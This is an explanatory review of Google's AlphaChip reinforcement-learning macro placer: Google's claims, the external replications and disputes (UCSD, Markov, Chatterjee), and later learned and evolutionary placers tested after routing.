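The seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, also contains AlphaChip layouts, according to Marini's (2025) post on Google's blog, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*. Goldie and colleagues mention other Alphabet hardware that they can't yet disclose.

By Markov's estimate of the energy that wires use, 6.2% less wire would save roughly 2–4% of the energy in those blocks, which is useful but small next to the gains from a new process node. The wire figures may also overstate the method's benefit. Google presumably used AlphaChip's layouts where they were good and kept the engineers' elsewhere, in which case the average leaves out the blocks where AlphaChip did worse. According to Guadarrama's slides, AlphaChip did better than the experts on 26 of 37 blocks of the TPU v5, equally well on 7 and worse on 4.

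In May 2020, Google also compared AlphaChip with two commercial placers in a blind study of 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip's layouts ranked better than the first tool's on 13 blocks, worse on four and equal on three. They ranked better than the second tool's on 15 blocks, worse on one and equal on four. Goldie and colleagues say that licence terms forbid publishing comparisons with these tools, so nobody outside Google can check the layouts or learn which tools were used.

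The use of these layouts in TPUs is still meaningful evidence. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after they scored better than the engineers' own. A team with a multi-billion-dollar chip to deliver has little reason to accept bad layouts for the sake of a research paper. Their use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't rule out that another method would have done as well.

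The chip designer MediaTek has extended Google's method for its own most advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*, both companies use it for a limited set of blocks, and people still do most of the layout work.

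## Did reinforcement learning beat the older methods?

Reinforcement learning mostly did not beat the older methods on public circuits. The most thorough outside test covered nine combinations of circuit and manufacturing process. In all nine, Cadence's commercial placer produced shorter wires than Google's AlphaChip, and human experts' layouts had better total negative slack (TNS). Simulated annealing also usually produced shorter wires than AlphaChip, with far less computing. Google says AlphaChip beats experts and commercial tools on Google's own TPU blocks, but it hasn't released those blocks, so nobody outside the company can check.

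### Google's internal critics

Some of the earliest criticism came from inside Google. In early 2022, Google researchers and outside co-authors, including Satrajit Chatterjee, wrote a manuscript titled "Stronger Baselines". "Stronger Baselines" argued that AlphaChip had looked good partly because the Nature paper compared it with weak versions of the older methods.

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) describes how critics changed the baselines used in the *Nature* paper. The annealer in that paper could swap, shift and mirror macros. The critics also let it move a macro anywhere on the grid and shuffle several at once, and they gave it a better starting layout and as much computing as the learned method. They also ran RePlAce on the full netlist. The *Nature* team had given it only a few thousand large clusters, which suit it badly because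 it works by spreading out very many small components.

With these changes, the older methods beat Google's method by about 20% on half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) on 17 public IBM circuits. One reason is probably that AlphaChip puts each macro at the centre of a grid cell, which spreads out small macros that could sit side by side. On one of the IBM circuits, its layout had a wirelength of 44.1, compared with 27.5 for RePlAce.

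Google declined to publish the manuscript. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the experiments did not support its conclusions. The AlphaChip team also gave the committee short scripts that produced much better results for reinforcement learning than the manuscript reported, and these results beat the improved annealer. Goldie and colleagues say they still don't know how the critics got their numbers. Outsiders can't settle this part of the dispute, because both sides used Google's private code and the critics also tested on private TPU blocks. But the method for the improved annealer became public, so others could try it.

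Google fired Chatterjee in 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination. In his amended complaint of February 2023, he alleges that the company dismissed him for objecting to fraudulent claims about the research, including claims made to a company with which Google was discussing a cloud deal worth more than $100 million. Goldie and colleagues quote a sworn statement from Google's side that Chatterjee told an investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. In July 2023 the court refused to dismiss the case, which means that his allegations, if true, could amount to illegal retaliation. The ruling doesn't settle whether the Nature results were sound.

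### The first San Diego study

Andrew Kahng of the University of California San Diego (UCSD) is the senior author of RePlAce, one of the placers AlphaChip was supposed to beat. He peer-reviewed the Nature paper and wrote the admiring commentary published with it, in which he said the results could "seem magical" to people in the field. After Google released part of its code in January 2022, his group spent more than a year trying to reproduce the results.

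In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's code with simulated annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's placer, Nvidia's AutoDMP and human experts. They had to rebuild two central pieces of the code, the proxy cost and the program that places the cell clusters, because Google had released them only in compiled form. They tested three open circuits, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process. In most cases, the human experts and simulated annealing did better than reinforcement learning.

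The UCSD team also found that the Nature paper did not report using rough starting positions for the cells, taken from synthesis, to form the clusters. In the team's test on Ariane, useful starting positions shortened the wires by up to 10%. Markov considers this omission serious because the positions came from a commercial tool.

Goldie and colleagues reply that the network never saw these positions. They also object to the UCSD team's test, which removed the information by placing all the cells at one point and so produced badly lopsided clusters. Later evidence favours Google on this question. When the UCSD team repeated the test with Google's newer code, adding a run with no positions, the finished layouts were about as good as before. Mirhoseini and colleagues should have mentioned the step, but it probably doesn't explain their results.

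The biggest objection was that the UCSD team had trained the network from scratch on each circuit instead of pre-training it. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who had both left Google by then, raised it in a statement in March 2023, a few days before Kahng presented the study at a conference. According to Communications of the ACM (2023), the UCSD team answered that nobody outside Google could replicate the pre-training, because the 20 TPU blocks and the pre-training code were private. Goldie and colleagues later called this incorrect, since pre-training only means running the same program on several circuits. Outsiders could have pre-trained on other circuits but not on Google's, and Google's own instructions at the time described training from scratch.

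### Nature's second review

Nature withdrew Kahng's commentary the day after it put its editor's note on the paper in September 2023. According to the retraction notice, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, he had changed his assessment since publication. Google told Retraction Watch that it had vetted the paper thoroughly and stood by it.

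The addendum that followed the review in 2024 did not satisfy the critics. Markov complained that its only new results came from one more private TPU block. A reader of the *Communications of the ACM* article *Updates Spark Uproar* pointed out that this block had much less wire than those in the paper and was only about 24% full, so even a careless layout might have done well on it.

Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has compared academic placers for over 20 years, said that Google could end the argument by running public test circuits. His chart of 18 circuits shows annealing using 17% more wire than RePlAce, and Google's method using 35% more. The figure for Google's method comes from the UCSD team's runs without pre-training. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results but received none.

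Nature's decision is some evidence in the paper's favor, because its editors had heard the critics' objections and still found little to correct. But the published outcome included no new comparison with stronger methods, and a paper can report its experiments accurately even if it compared its method only with weak alternatives.

### Markov's meta-analysis and the reply

Igor Markov, a former University of Michigan professor who has worked on placement for many years, wrote the harshest critique. In the first version, Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, argued that two independent evaluations had shown Google's method to be worse than experts, annealing and commercial software. The 2024 version in Communications of the ACM followed. He ran no experiments of his own. His main points were:

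- The "six hours" in the Nature paper left out pre-training and also covered only the macros, whereas RePlAce and commercial tools place every component.
- The paper had results for only five TPU blocks and didn't give their macro counts or how full they were.
- The proxy cost ignores timing, and timing varies a lot from run to run. In repeated runs on Ariane, the standard deviation of TNS was more than half its average. The timing gains in the Nature paper might therefore be luck, or the work of the commercial tool that finished the layouts.
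- The training and test blocks may have been too similar. A 2022 follow-up by Google researchers found that pre-training on varied TPU blocks saved time without improving the result. Pre-training on earlier versions of the same block did improve it a little.
- The use of AlphaChip's layouts in TPUs might be "dogfooding", a company's habit of using its own products even when they are inferior, on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed.

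Markov also accused Goldie and colleagues of cherry-picking and misreporting. They deny this and say he offers no evidence for it, and his article does make a much stronger case that information is missing than that there was misconduct. They call the dogfooding theory absurd, because Google cares far more about the efficiency of its TPUs than about a research paper. That is a fair reply, though it doesn't show that AlphaChip's layouts were better than Cadence's would have been.

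Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov co-authored "Stronger Baselines", one of the two evaluations he presented as separate, and worked at Synopsys, which sells competing software. He disclosed neither in the article. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the journal, has since attached an expression of concern to the article, and in 2026 was still investigating its content and disclosures. Markov's co-authorship weakens his argument that separate groups had reached the same conclusion, but it doesn't affect the UCSD results, which he had no part in. Goldie and Mirhoseini have a commercial interest too, having founded a chip-design company called Ricursive.

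Most of Goldie and colleagues' reply concerns the UCSD study. Besides the missing pre-training, they list four problems:

- The UCSD team used 26 experience collectors, the processes that play the placement game and record the results, while the Nature team used 512.
- It used eight GPUs instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early. In the four runs with published training curves, two had gone off course and two were still improving.
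- Its test circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below. Wiring gets crowded at a lower density on the newer processes, so the proxy cost might need different weights.

Goldie and colleagues add that they couldn't check the results, because the UCSD team had not supplied the synthesised netlists despite more than ten requests. Markov says that Google's own engineers reviewed the UCSD paper and raised no objections, but Goldie and colleagues say the engineers had warned about the small amount of computing and the untuned weights.

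### The San Diego team's second attempt

The UCSD team then repeated the study, mainly to address these objections. A journal accepted the updated study in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

| Objection | 2023 study | Update |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Training from scratch | Also fine-tuned Google's released model |
| 512 collectors in the Nature paper | 26 | 256 |
| 16 GPUs in the Nature paper | 8 | 8 |
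| Training stopped early | 200 iterations | 400 iterations, with repeats if training failed |
| Old manufacturing processes | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Cheng and colleagues at UCSD still used less computing power than Google. They defend this by citing Google's 2022 follow-up paper, which states that extra collectors speed up training without changing the quality, and recommends eight GPUs with the same batch size as in the Nature work. They therefore expected their runs to be slower than Google's but no worse in quality. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better layouts, but that experiment used at most eight.

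On Google's version of Ariane, the fine-tuned network reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published reference result. The setup is therefore unlikely to have been badly broken.

The main comparison used the three circuits from the first study, which have 133 to 324 macros and about 100,000 to 2.7 million standard cells. Each was tested in an open 45-nanometre process, a commercial 12-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries, and an academic 7-nanometre process called ASAP7. Cadence's Innovus ran the full flow for every set of macro positions, so the results were measured after routing, unlike those in the Nature paper.

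BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process gives an idea of the differences:

| Method | Routed wire (m) | TNS (ns) | Proxy cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 47.8 | −1,203 | 1.06 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 33.2 | −1,487 | 0.97 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | −3,013 | 0.88 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | −868 | 1.15 | 0.3 |
| Cadence | 23.1 | −356 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
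| Human experts | 25.9 | −322 | 1.26 | under 12 hours of work |

The CPU-hours count each GPU as ten processors, the same conversion used in the Nature paper. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, fine-tuning AlphaChip on this circuit cost about $2,100, and annealing cost about $36.

The next table covers all nine cases. It shows how often each older method beat the fine-tuned AlphaChip, counted from the published measurements.

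| Method | Shorter routed wire | Better TNS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Cadence | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had better TNS than annealing in six cases, but their published figures show five. On average, wires were about 10% shorter with annealing and about 21% shorter with Cadence than with AlphaChip. Power varied less, with Cadence's layouts using between 8% less and 2% more than AlphaChip's.

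AlphaChip and annealing are nearly tied on timing, and results vary so much between runs that any single one means little. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, nine runs of AlphaChip from scratch produced total negative slack (TNS) ranging from −60 to −355 nanoseconds, while ten annealing runs ranged from −37 to −141. Annealing had the better average, −94 against −160, and its wires were 11% shorter. AlphaChip's training was also less dependable, sometimes converging and sometimes failing with the same machine, circuit and random seed.

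AlphaChip did best against annealing on MemPool Group, which has the most macros of the three designs. Its proxy cost was lower than annealing's in all three processes, and the two methods' wire lengths were within about 2% of each other. One likely reason is that the UCSD team limited annealing to 12 hours, so annealing ran only a quarter as many iterations on MemPool Group as on Ariane. But the experts' and Cadence's layouts had shorter wires than either method's in all three processes.

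Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with over 500 macros. To test at that size, the UCSD team joined four copies of Google's Ariane into a circuit with 532 macros. Fine-tuning AlphaChip took 189 hours, while annealing took 10 hours and reached a slightly lower proxy cost and 12% less estimated wirelength. Google's public files for Ariane lack the timing information needed for a full run, so the team could only estimate the wirelength.

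Goldie and colleagues think it's unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later. The UCSD team therefore also ran the 2019 version of Cadence's placer, which was on sale before the Nature paper appeared. On the 7-nanometre Ariane circuit, Cadence's wires were 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its timing, measured by total negative slack, was somewhat worse.

Other researchers have independently reproduced the UCSD team's annealing results. According to Cheng and colleagues, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the Nature paper's claims by November 2025.

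### Proxy cost and final timing

AlphaChip's proxy cost is a weak guide to the quality of the finished chip. In its first study, the UCSD team tested how well this cost ranked Ariane layouts in the 45-nanometre process. Goldie and colleagues objected that the study covered only one old process and only layouts with a cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the team's own results. The update used 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane in the 7-nanometre process, all with a cost below 1.0.

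The measure was the Kendall rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of layouts that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half of them.

| Final measurement | Rank correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
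| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| TNS | 0.09 | 55% |
| Worst negative slack (WNS) | 0.05 | 53% |

The layout with the lower proxy cost has better timing only slightly more often than chance would predict. Chen and Han found a similar result for wirelength alone.

Goldie and colleagues aren't worried by weak correlations between the proxy cost and the final results. They compare the proxy cost to next-word prediction, which language models are trained on and which is also a noisy stand-in for the real goal. They also cite AutoDMP, whose developers used similar costs and found that these track the final results. The UCSD test does cover a narrow range, since all 30 layouts came from one program and were fairly good, which lowers any correlation.

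The comparison between methods covers a much wider range, but the proxy cost predicts the quality of the final layout no better there. In all nine cases, the experts' layouts had a worse proxy cost than the fine-tuned AlphaChip's but better TNS. AlphaChip or annealing, which both optimise the proxy cost directly, always had the lowest proxy cost, yet Cadence's placer, which doesn't optimise it, had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Much of AlphaChip's problem may therefore come from the proxy cost rather than from reinforcement learning, though a better proxy would help annealing too.

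### What pre-training added

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. Fine-tuning Google's released model gave shorter wires than training from scratch in seven of the eight cases where both worked, and on BlackParrot the wires were 16–31% shorter. In the ninth case, MemPool Group at 7 nanometres, training from scratch failed. So the 2023 study understated what AlphaChip can do on large circuits, but the fine-tuned model still usually did worse than the older methods.

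Cheng and colleagues also pre-trained a network themselves, following Google's advice to use variants of the target circuit. For Ariane they made seven variants by mirroring the positions of the pins along the edge or shifting them by 3% of the side's length. They pre-trained on these for 200 iterations and then fine-tuned on the original. Training from scratch reached a good layout about as fast, whereas Google's researchers had found it five times slower. Cheng's network also produced worse layouts than Google's, which had been pre-trained on 20 different TPU blocks.

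Pre-training had a clearer benefit on the 532-macro circuit. Training from scratch failed in three attempts, while both pre-trained networks learned to place the circuit. The network pre-trained on smaller versions of the circuit improved sharply after about 50 hours, then gained only another 4% over the next 125. Google's pre-trained network started lower than this one but finished higher.

Pre-training didn't always work on larger or more varied material. With MemPool Group at 45 nanometres, it succeeded when it used three or four variants of the circuit and failed with five or seven. In the 12-nanometre process it failed every time. It also failed on the 532-macro circuit alone, although it worked on the versions with 133 and 266 macros. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that more training blocks lead to better layouts. The UCSD runs don't contradict that, because the MemPool Group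 tests lasted only 50 iterations and used about 250 collectors. The UCSD team didn't settle how much more computing pre-training would need.

### What outsiders haven't tested

Nobody outside Google has compared AlphaChip with other methods on a TPU block. Google's blind study of 20 blocks, in which AlphaChip beat two commercial placers, may well be correct. The TPU blocks might suit AlphaChip better than the UCSD circuits do, especially because the network was pre-trained on blocks from the same family of chips. Markov would call that a flaw in the test, but it would be a real advantage for Google, because its engineers design one TPU after another.

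The full version of Google's pre-training is also untested. The released network was pre-trained on 20 private blocks, so outsiders can't repeat the process, vary the data or check whether a test block was among the 20.

The UCSD team also left AlphaChip's current form, which uses DREAMPlace to place the cell clusters, out of its main comparison. It wanted to test the method in the Nature paper, not a combination of that method and a placer already known to work well. It later ran the newer version on three circuits, but the journal's reviewers advised against including the results. The team also didn't tune the weights of the proxy cost for each process, although Google's engineers had suggested doing so.

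Google could answer most of these questions by running its internal version on the UCSD circuits, which are public, as are the scripts for the open processes. Goldie and colleagues say they have already used public circuits, Ariane and a set from a 2015 contest. But Markov notes that the contest circuits have only a handful of macros each, so they are a poor test for a macro placer. In December 2024 the editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM invited Google's researchers to submit their technical reply for peer review. As of 2026, Google had not published a comparison with the older methods on public circuits that have hundreds of macros.

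## Do newer learned placers improve the finished chip?

Some newer placers improve finished layouts, but so far only on fairly small public circuits. Most learned placers that followed AlphaChip minimize estimated wirelength, which poorly predicts the routed chip's speed, so several papers from 2026 report post-route results. The best placer in these papers cut total negative slack by about half compared with OpenROAD's macro placer, though a placer without a trained model cut it by 39%. None of the papers' main comparisons includes Cadence's commercial placer, which produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine of the San Diego team's tests.

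### Reinforcement learning with a score for every move

AlphaChip gets a single score once all the macros are in place. MaskPlace, from 2022, scores every move by how much the new macro adds to the half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) between macros. It treats the chip as an image. Before each move, it draws three maps of the grid, showing where the earlier macros are, which positions are legal, and how much HPWL each position would add. Suppose a net already joins pins at (0,0) and (3,1), so its HPWL is 4. Putting its next pin at (1,4) would raise this to 7, so the third map shows 3 there. Positions inside the box around the existing pins show 0. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, turns the maps into a probability for every grid cell.

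The frequent scores make training steadier, but they also lead the placer to bunch connected macros together. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Re2MaP* that this often makes the finished chip worse. MaskRegulate (2024) adjusts an existing layout instead of filling an empty one. It also rewards placing macros near the edge of the chip, where engineers usually put them to keep the middle free for standard cells.

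Shi and colleagues trained MaskPlace and MaskRegulate for about eight hours each on each of seven public designs with 10 to 136 macros. They then ran the layouts through the full OpenROAD flow in a 45-nanometre process. MaskRegulate's routed wires were longer than MaskPlace's on five designs, but its total negative slack, a measure of timing violations, was better on five.

The team judged both methods inferior to traditional ones, but its results for MaskRegulate were more mixed. MaskRegulate had better TNS than Hier-RTLMP, the annealing-based placer built into OpenROAD, on six of the seven designs. But it also had longer wires and used more power on six, and Hier-RTLMP needed at most about two minutes per design.

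The best timing came from the team's own placer, Re2MaP, which has no trained model. It first runs DREAMPlace to place the macros mainly for short wirelength. It then shifts them onto an ellipse near the edge of the chip and packs groups of similar macros into the corners. An evolutionary search looks for the packing with the lowest penalty for scattered groups, blocked edge pins and notches (small gaps that cells can't use well). Re2MaP fixes some of the macros in place and repeats the process for the rest. Compared with Hier-RTLMP, it improved worst negative slack (WNS) by 10% and TNS by 34% on average, and it never took more than 11 minutes.

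Re2MaP's penalties are hand-written versions of what experts do. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, tried to learn them from examples instead. For one circuit in each of two benchmark sets, they collected 50 layouts made with the help of a human expert, and split each layout into a sequence of moves. For every move, they paired the expert's position with a random legal one and trained a reward model $r$ to increase

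$$\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{expert}} - r_{\text{random}}\right),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model scores both positions equally, σ gives 0.5. If it scores the expert's position 2 points higher, σ gives 0.88. A network like MaskPlace's then trains on the learned reward.

On the circuits used for training, this model picked the expert's position almost every time, but it did much worse on a very different circuit. A second version, which infers the reward from whole sequences of moves, copied the training layouts less exactly but did better on new circuits. Compared with MaskPlace, it shortened the wires by 5.4% on average and cut overflow (wiring demand beyond the available tracks) by more than 70% on contest circuits from 2015, measured after an early global routing pass. It ranked lower on worst negative slack (WNS), a measure of timing, than on its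 other scores. Chen and colleagues also ran six open designs through detailed routing. On Ariane, both versions did better than MaskPlace and about as well as the expert, but Ariane was one of the two circuits used for training.

### ChiPBench: short wires and slow chips

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested six AI-based placers in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, evaluates the finished chip by taking layouts of 20 circuits through the complete OpenROAD flow. According to Chen and Han, all six placers produced worse power, performance and area (PPA) than Hier-RTLMP. The correlation between the macros' half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) and the final worst negative slack (WNS), a measure of timing, was −0.08, so wirelength was a very poor predictor of speed.

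Wang and colleagues point to two neglected factors, regularity and dataflow. A regular layout lines up macros of the same size in blocks without gaps. Shi and colleagues explain that power wires often can't reliably reach cells in the narrow gaps of an irregular layout. Dataflow is the path data takes from one macro to the next through the registers in between. The HPWL between macros doesn't capture dataflow because it counts only direct connections.

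The results behind these averages vary widely between circuits. Chen and Han list ChiPBench's figures for five circuits. MaskRegulate's TNS was 16–86% better than Hier-RTLMP's on four of them, but on the fifth it was 3.4 times as large as Hier-RTLMP's, which made MaskRegulate's average worse.

Learned placers still commonly optimise half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) because measurements taken after routing require too much computation during training, according to *DiversePlace* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for macro placement.

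### Evolutionary search

A black-box search proposes a layout, gets a score, and uses the scores so far to propose another. It needs no gradient or trained network. Simulated annealing is the oldest example in chip placement. The benchmark *BBOPlace-Bench* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares five search algorithms, including annealing, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation. Each can describe a layout as a sequence pair, a list of grid coordinates, or the settings of DREAMPlace.

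With grid coordinates, the program treats the proposed positions as suggestions and places the macros one at a time, moving each to the legal cell that adds the least HPWL. It finds that cell with the same kind of map as MaskPlace. In this setting, a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of layouts and creates new ones from the better ones, was competitive with analytical and reinforcement-learning placers. Grid coordinates and DREAMPlace settings generally ranked above sequence pairs. The benchmark's timing figures come from early global routing, and Xue and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations, not as a final ranking.

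EGPlace, from 2025, also keeps a population of layouts. In each step it removes a fixed share of the macros from one layout, favouring those that score badly on wirelength, congestion or overlap, and puts them back in better places. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning*, suspected that this concentrates the search on similar layouts. Their program, C2FPlace, makes more random choices:

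1. It builds 20 starting layouts, each by placing macros one at a time where they add the least HPWL.
2. It draws five layouts at random and takes the best of them as the parent.
3. It removes a random set of macros from the parent, a large share early in the run and a smaller one later, and reinserts them one by one.
4. If the new layout beats the worst one in the population, it takes that one's place.
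5. At the end, the program makes small moves, finer than the grid, to the macros whose pins lie on the edges of a net's box.

On eight circuits from a 2005 contest, the HPWL between macros was on average 17.8% lower than EGPlace's and 17.9% lower than RollPlace's, another search method. The last step reduced HPWL by only 0.3%, so almost all the gain came from the first four.

Liu and colleagues also estimated timing and power on a 2025 benchmark, after placing the cells but before routing. They left out the circuit with 136 macros and used their method to place the standard cells of the other five, which have at most about 12,000 each. C2FPlace had the best average rank for timing. The final step shortened the wires on all five circuits but made timing worse on two. On one of these, the wires became 1.5% shorter and TNS 12% worse. On the other, C2FPlace's wires were less than a third as long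 as those of WireMask-EA, an older evolutionary method, but its estimated power was 47% higher.

Routing can reverse the ranking entirely. EGPlace had a lower macro HPWL than DREAMPlace on six of the seven 2005 circuits for which Liu and colleagues list both. The team behind *See it to Place it* ran several placers through detailed routing in a 45-nanometre process and measured the total wire in metres:

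| Placer | Ariane-133 | Ariane-136 | BlackParrot | BP-Quad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hier-RTLMP | 6.91 | 7.46 | 6.11 | 52.6 |
| DREAMPlace 4.3.0 | 5.93 | 6.43 | 5.71 | 45.9 |
| WireMask-EA | 7.51 | 7.27 | 6.88 | 58.2 |
| EGPlace | 7.12 | 7.13 | 7.32 | 58.4 |

EGPlace's routed wires were 11–28% longer than DREAMPlace's, and one of its three runs on each Ariane circuit failed to route. This is probably because EGPlace minimises the length of the wires between macros, while most of the wire on a chip connects standard cells. DREAMPlace places macros and standard cells together.

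### Generating a whole layout at once

Methods that place one macro at a time can't correct an early mistake. Generative models avoid this problem by moving all the macros at once, much as image generators produce all the pixels together.

There are too few public chip layouts to train a diffusion model for placement. ChipDiffusion, from 2025, instead trains on synthetic layouts, made by scattering rectangles at random and then connecting neighbouring ones, so each layout is a good solution for its own netlist. The network learns to remove random noise added to the rectangles' positions. For a new circuit, it starts from random positions and removes the noise in 1,000 small steps. Each step also nudges the macros towards shorter wires and less overlap, though some overlap can remain.

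Xie, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPlace*, replaced the noise removal with flow matching, which teaches the network to move macros along straight lines. For a macro that starts at $x_0$ and should end at $x_1$, the position at time $t$ between 0 and 1 is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and the network learns to predict the velocity, $x_1 - x_0$. A macro that has to go from 2 to 10 has a velocity of 8 throughout. Straight paths need fewer steps, and FlowPlace takes only 20 to 50.

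FlowPlace also removes overlaps while it places the macros. At each step it predicts each macro's final position by extending its current motion, shifts any macros that would overlap to free grid cells, and steers towards the corrected positions. Suppose a macro is at position 4 a quarter of the way through a 20-step run ($t$ = 0.25), and its predicted final position of 10 is already taken. If the program picks 11 instead, the next step moves the macro to 4.7 rather than 4.4.

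The third change was to the training data. FlowPlace's synthetic layouts put macros near the edge of the chip, with a probability that falls with the square of the distance from it. Training on these layouts gave better average ranks for wirelength, timing and congestion than training on random ones. The network therefore partly learned to place macros near the edge, a rule that MaskRegulate includes in its reward.

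Xie and colleagues tested FlowPlace on the eight 2015 contest circuits after early global routing, and on six open 45-nanometre designs after detailed routing. None of these circuits were in its training data, and it produced each layout within seconds. On the contest circuits, FlowPlace had the least congestion, measured by horizontal overflow, in all eight cases. Its timing results were mixed. On superblue7, for example, its worst negative slack was −95 nanoseconds, worse than the −55 of EfficientPlace, a reinforcement-learning placer.

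After detailed routing, FlowPlace had 11–25% better TNS than DREAMPlace 4.1.0 on five of the six open designs, but its wires were longer on five of the six. This is more evidence that timing and total wirelength are only loosely related, and it suggests that keeping macros at the edge helps timing even where it lengthens the wires. The comparison doesn't include Hier-RTLMP or Re2MaP, which also tend to keep macros at the edge.

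### Language models in the search

A vision-language model is an AI model that accepts both images and text. In *See it to Place it*, researchers from Harvard and Google DeepMind use one to suggest where macros should go. Their system, VeoPlace, doesn't retrain the model or let it place anything directly. In each round, DREAMPlace first produces eight layouts on its own. The model then receives pictures, coordinates and HPWL scores of up to 25 earlier layouts and returns eight sets of suggested regions, covering at most 256 macros. DREAMPlace runs eight more times with an extra term in its objective,

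$$\lambda_A \sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2,$$

which pulls each macro from its position $x_i$ towards the suggested position $\hat{x}_i$. The weight $\lambda_A$ is only 0.01, because stronger pulls gave worse results. A full search takes 2,000 DREAMPlace runs and 125 calls to the model.

VeoPlace gave small gains on all eight 2015 contest circuits tested, with HPWL 0.5–4.4% lower than the best of 2,000 runs of DREAMPlace 4.3.0 alone. These figures are for the whole chip after placing and legalising the standard cells, averaged over five random seeds. VeoPlace helped the learned placer ChiPFormer more, lowering HPWL by up to 32% on nine of ten circuits but raising it by 12% on the tenth.

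VeoPlace was compared with two versions that replaced the language model's suggestions, one with random regions and the other with the best layout so far. Both did worse on all eight circuits despite having twice as many runs, so the model does contribute something.

It is less clear that spatial reasoning, the idea behind the method, explains its results. Removing the pictures, removing the text or attaching the wrong picture to each layout changed the results by less than 0.8%, and every version still beat DREAMPlace. An open model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, did about as well as Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

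VeoPlace's post-route gains over DREAMPlace are also small. On the four 45-nanometre designs, the routed wires were 1–3% shorter on three and slightly longer on Ariane-133. TNS improved by 15% on Ariane-133 and was almost unchanged on the others. VeoPlace's model calls cost about $7 and take about two hours per circuit, adding 2–7% to the running time, which implies that the DREAMPlace runs take 30–100 hours on one GPU.

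EvoPlace instead has language models rewrite the optimisation algorithm inside an analytical placer. An improved algorithm could work on any circuit without further calls to the model, whereas VeoPlace has to restart its search for each one. But choosing an algorithm for low HPWL would have the same weakness as choosing a layout that way. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (September 2026) covers macro placement by reasoning models and ways to benchmark it.

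### Training on timing after routing

Chen and Han's PPAPlace, from August 2026, directly addresses the problem that ChiPBench exposed. It trains a network to predict a layout's timing after global routing, then uses the network's gradient to improve the layout. An earlier placer, LaMPlace, also learned from timing, but from estimates made before the clock tree was built. Chen and Han had found that such estimates hardly agree with the final result.

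The training data came from running DREAMPlace with random settings on ten circuits and keeping 500 layouts of each. Global routing for all 5,000 layouts took about 63 hours with 16 parallel processes. One part of the network processes a graph of the macros and their connections, and the other processes five maps of the chip that show things like cell density and wiring demand. Together they predict WNS, TNS, power and area.

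Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so the program can work out how moving a cell slightly would change the predicted timing. PPAPlace adds this to DREAMPlace's objective:

$$\text{wirelength} + \lambda_d \cdot \text{density} + \lambda_p \left(\widehat{\text{WNS}} + \widehat{\text{TNS}}\right).$$

The hats mark predictions, and larger values mean worse timing. The weight $\lambda_p$ stays at zero for the first 200 iterations, because the network cannot usefully predict timing for the chaotic early layouts, and then rises gradually. A second stage takes the finished layout and moves the macros another 30 steps along the timing gradient. The first stage takes less than a minute, compared with 24 seconds for DREAMPlace.

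Chen and Han tested PPAPlace on five ChiPBench circuits outside its training set. The table gives average timing violations after detailed routing as a multiple of Hier-RTLMP's, so numbers below 1 are better.

| Placer | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| LaMPlace | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| MaskRegulate | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Re2MaP | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PPAPlace | 0.78 | 0.49 |

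Of the earlier methods, DREAMPlace had the shortest estimated wires but the worst timing. PPAPlace runs on top of DREAMPlace, so most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the timing prediction. PPAPlace's power was within 2% of Hier-RTLMP's, and its routed wire length was within 3% of DREAMPlace's.

Some of the gain depends on the test circuits resembling the training circuits. TNS improved by 59% on the three test circuits that are closely related to training circuits, and by 38% on the two Ariane circuits, which have no relatives in the training set. The 38% improvement is about the same as Re2MaP's average over all five circuits.

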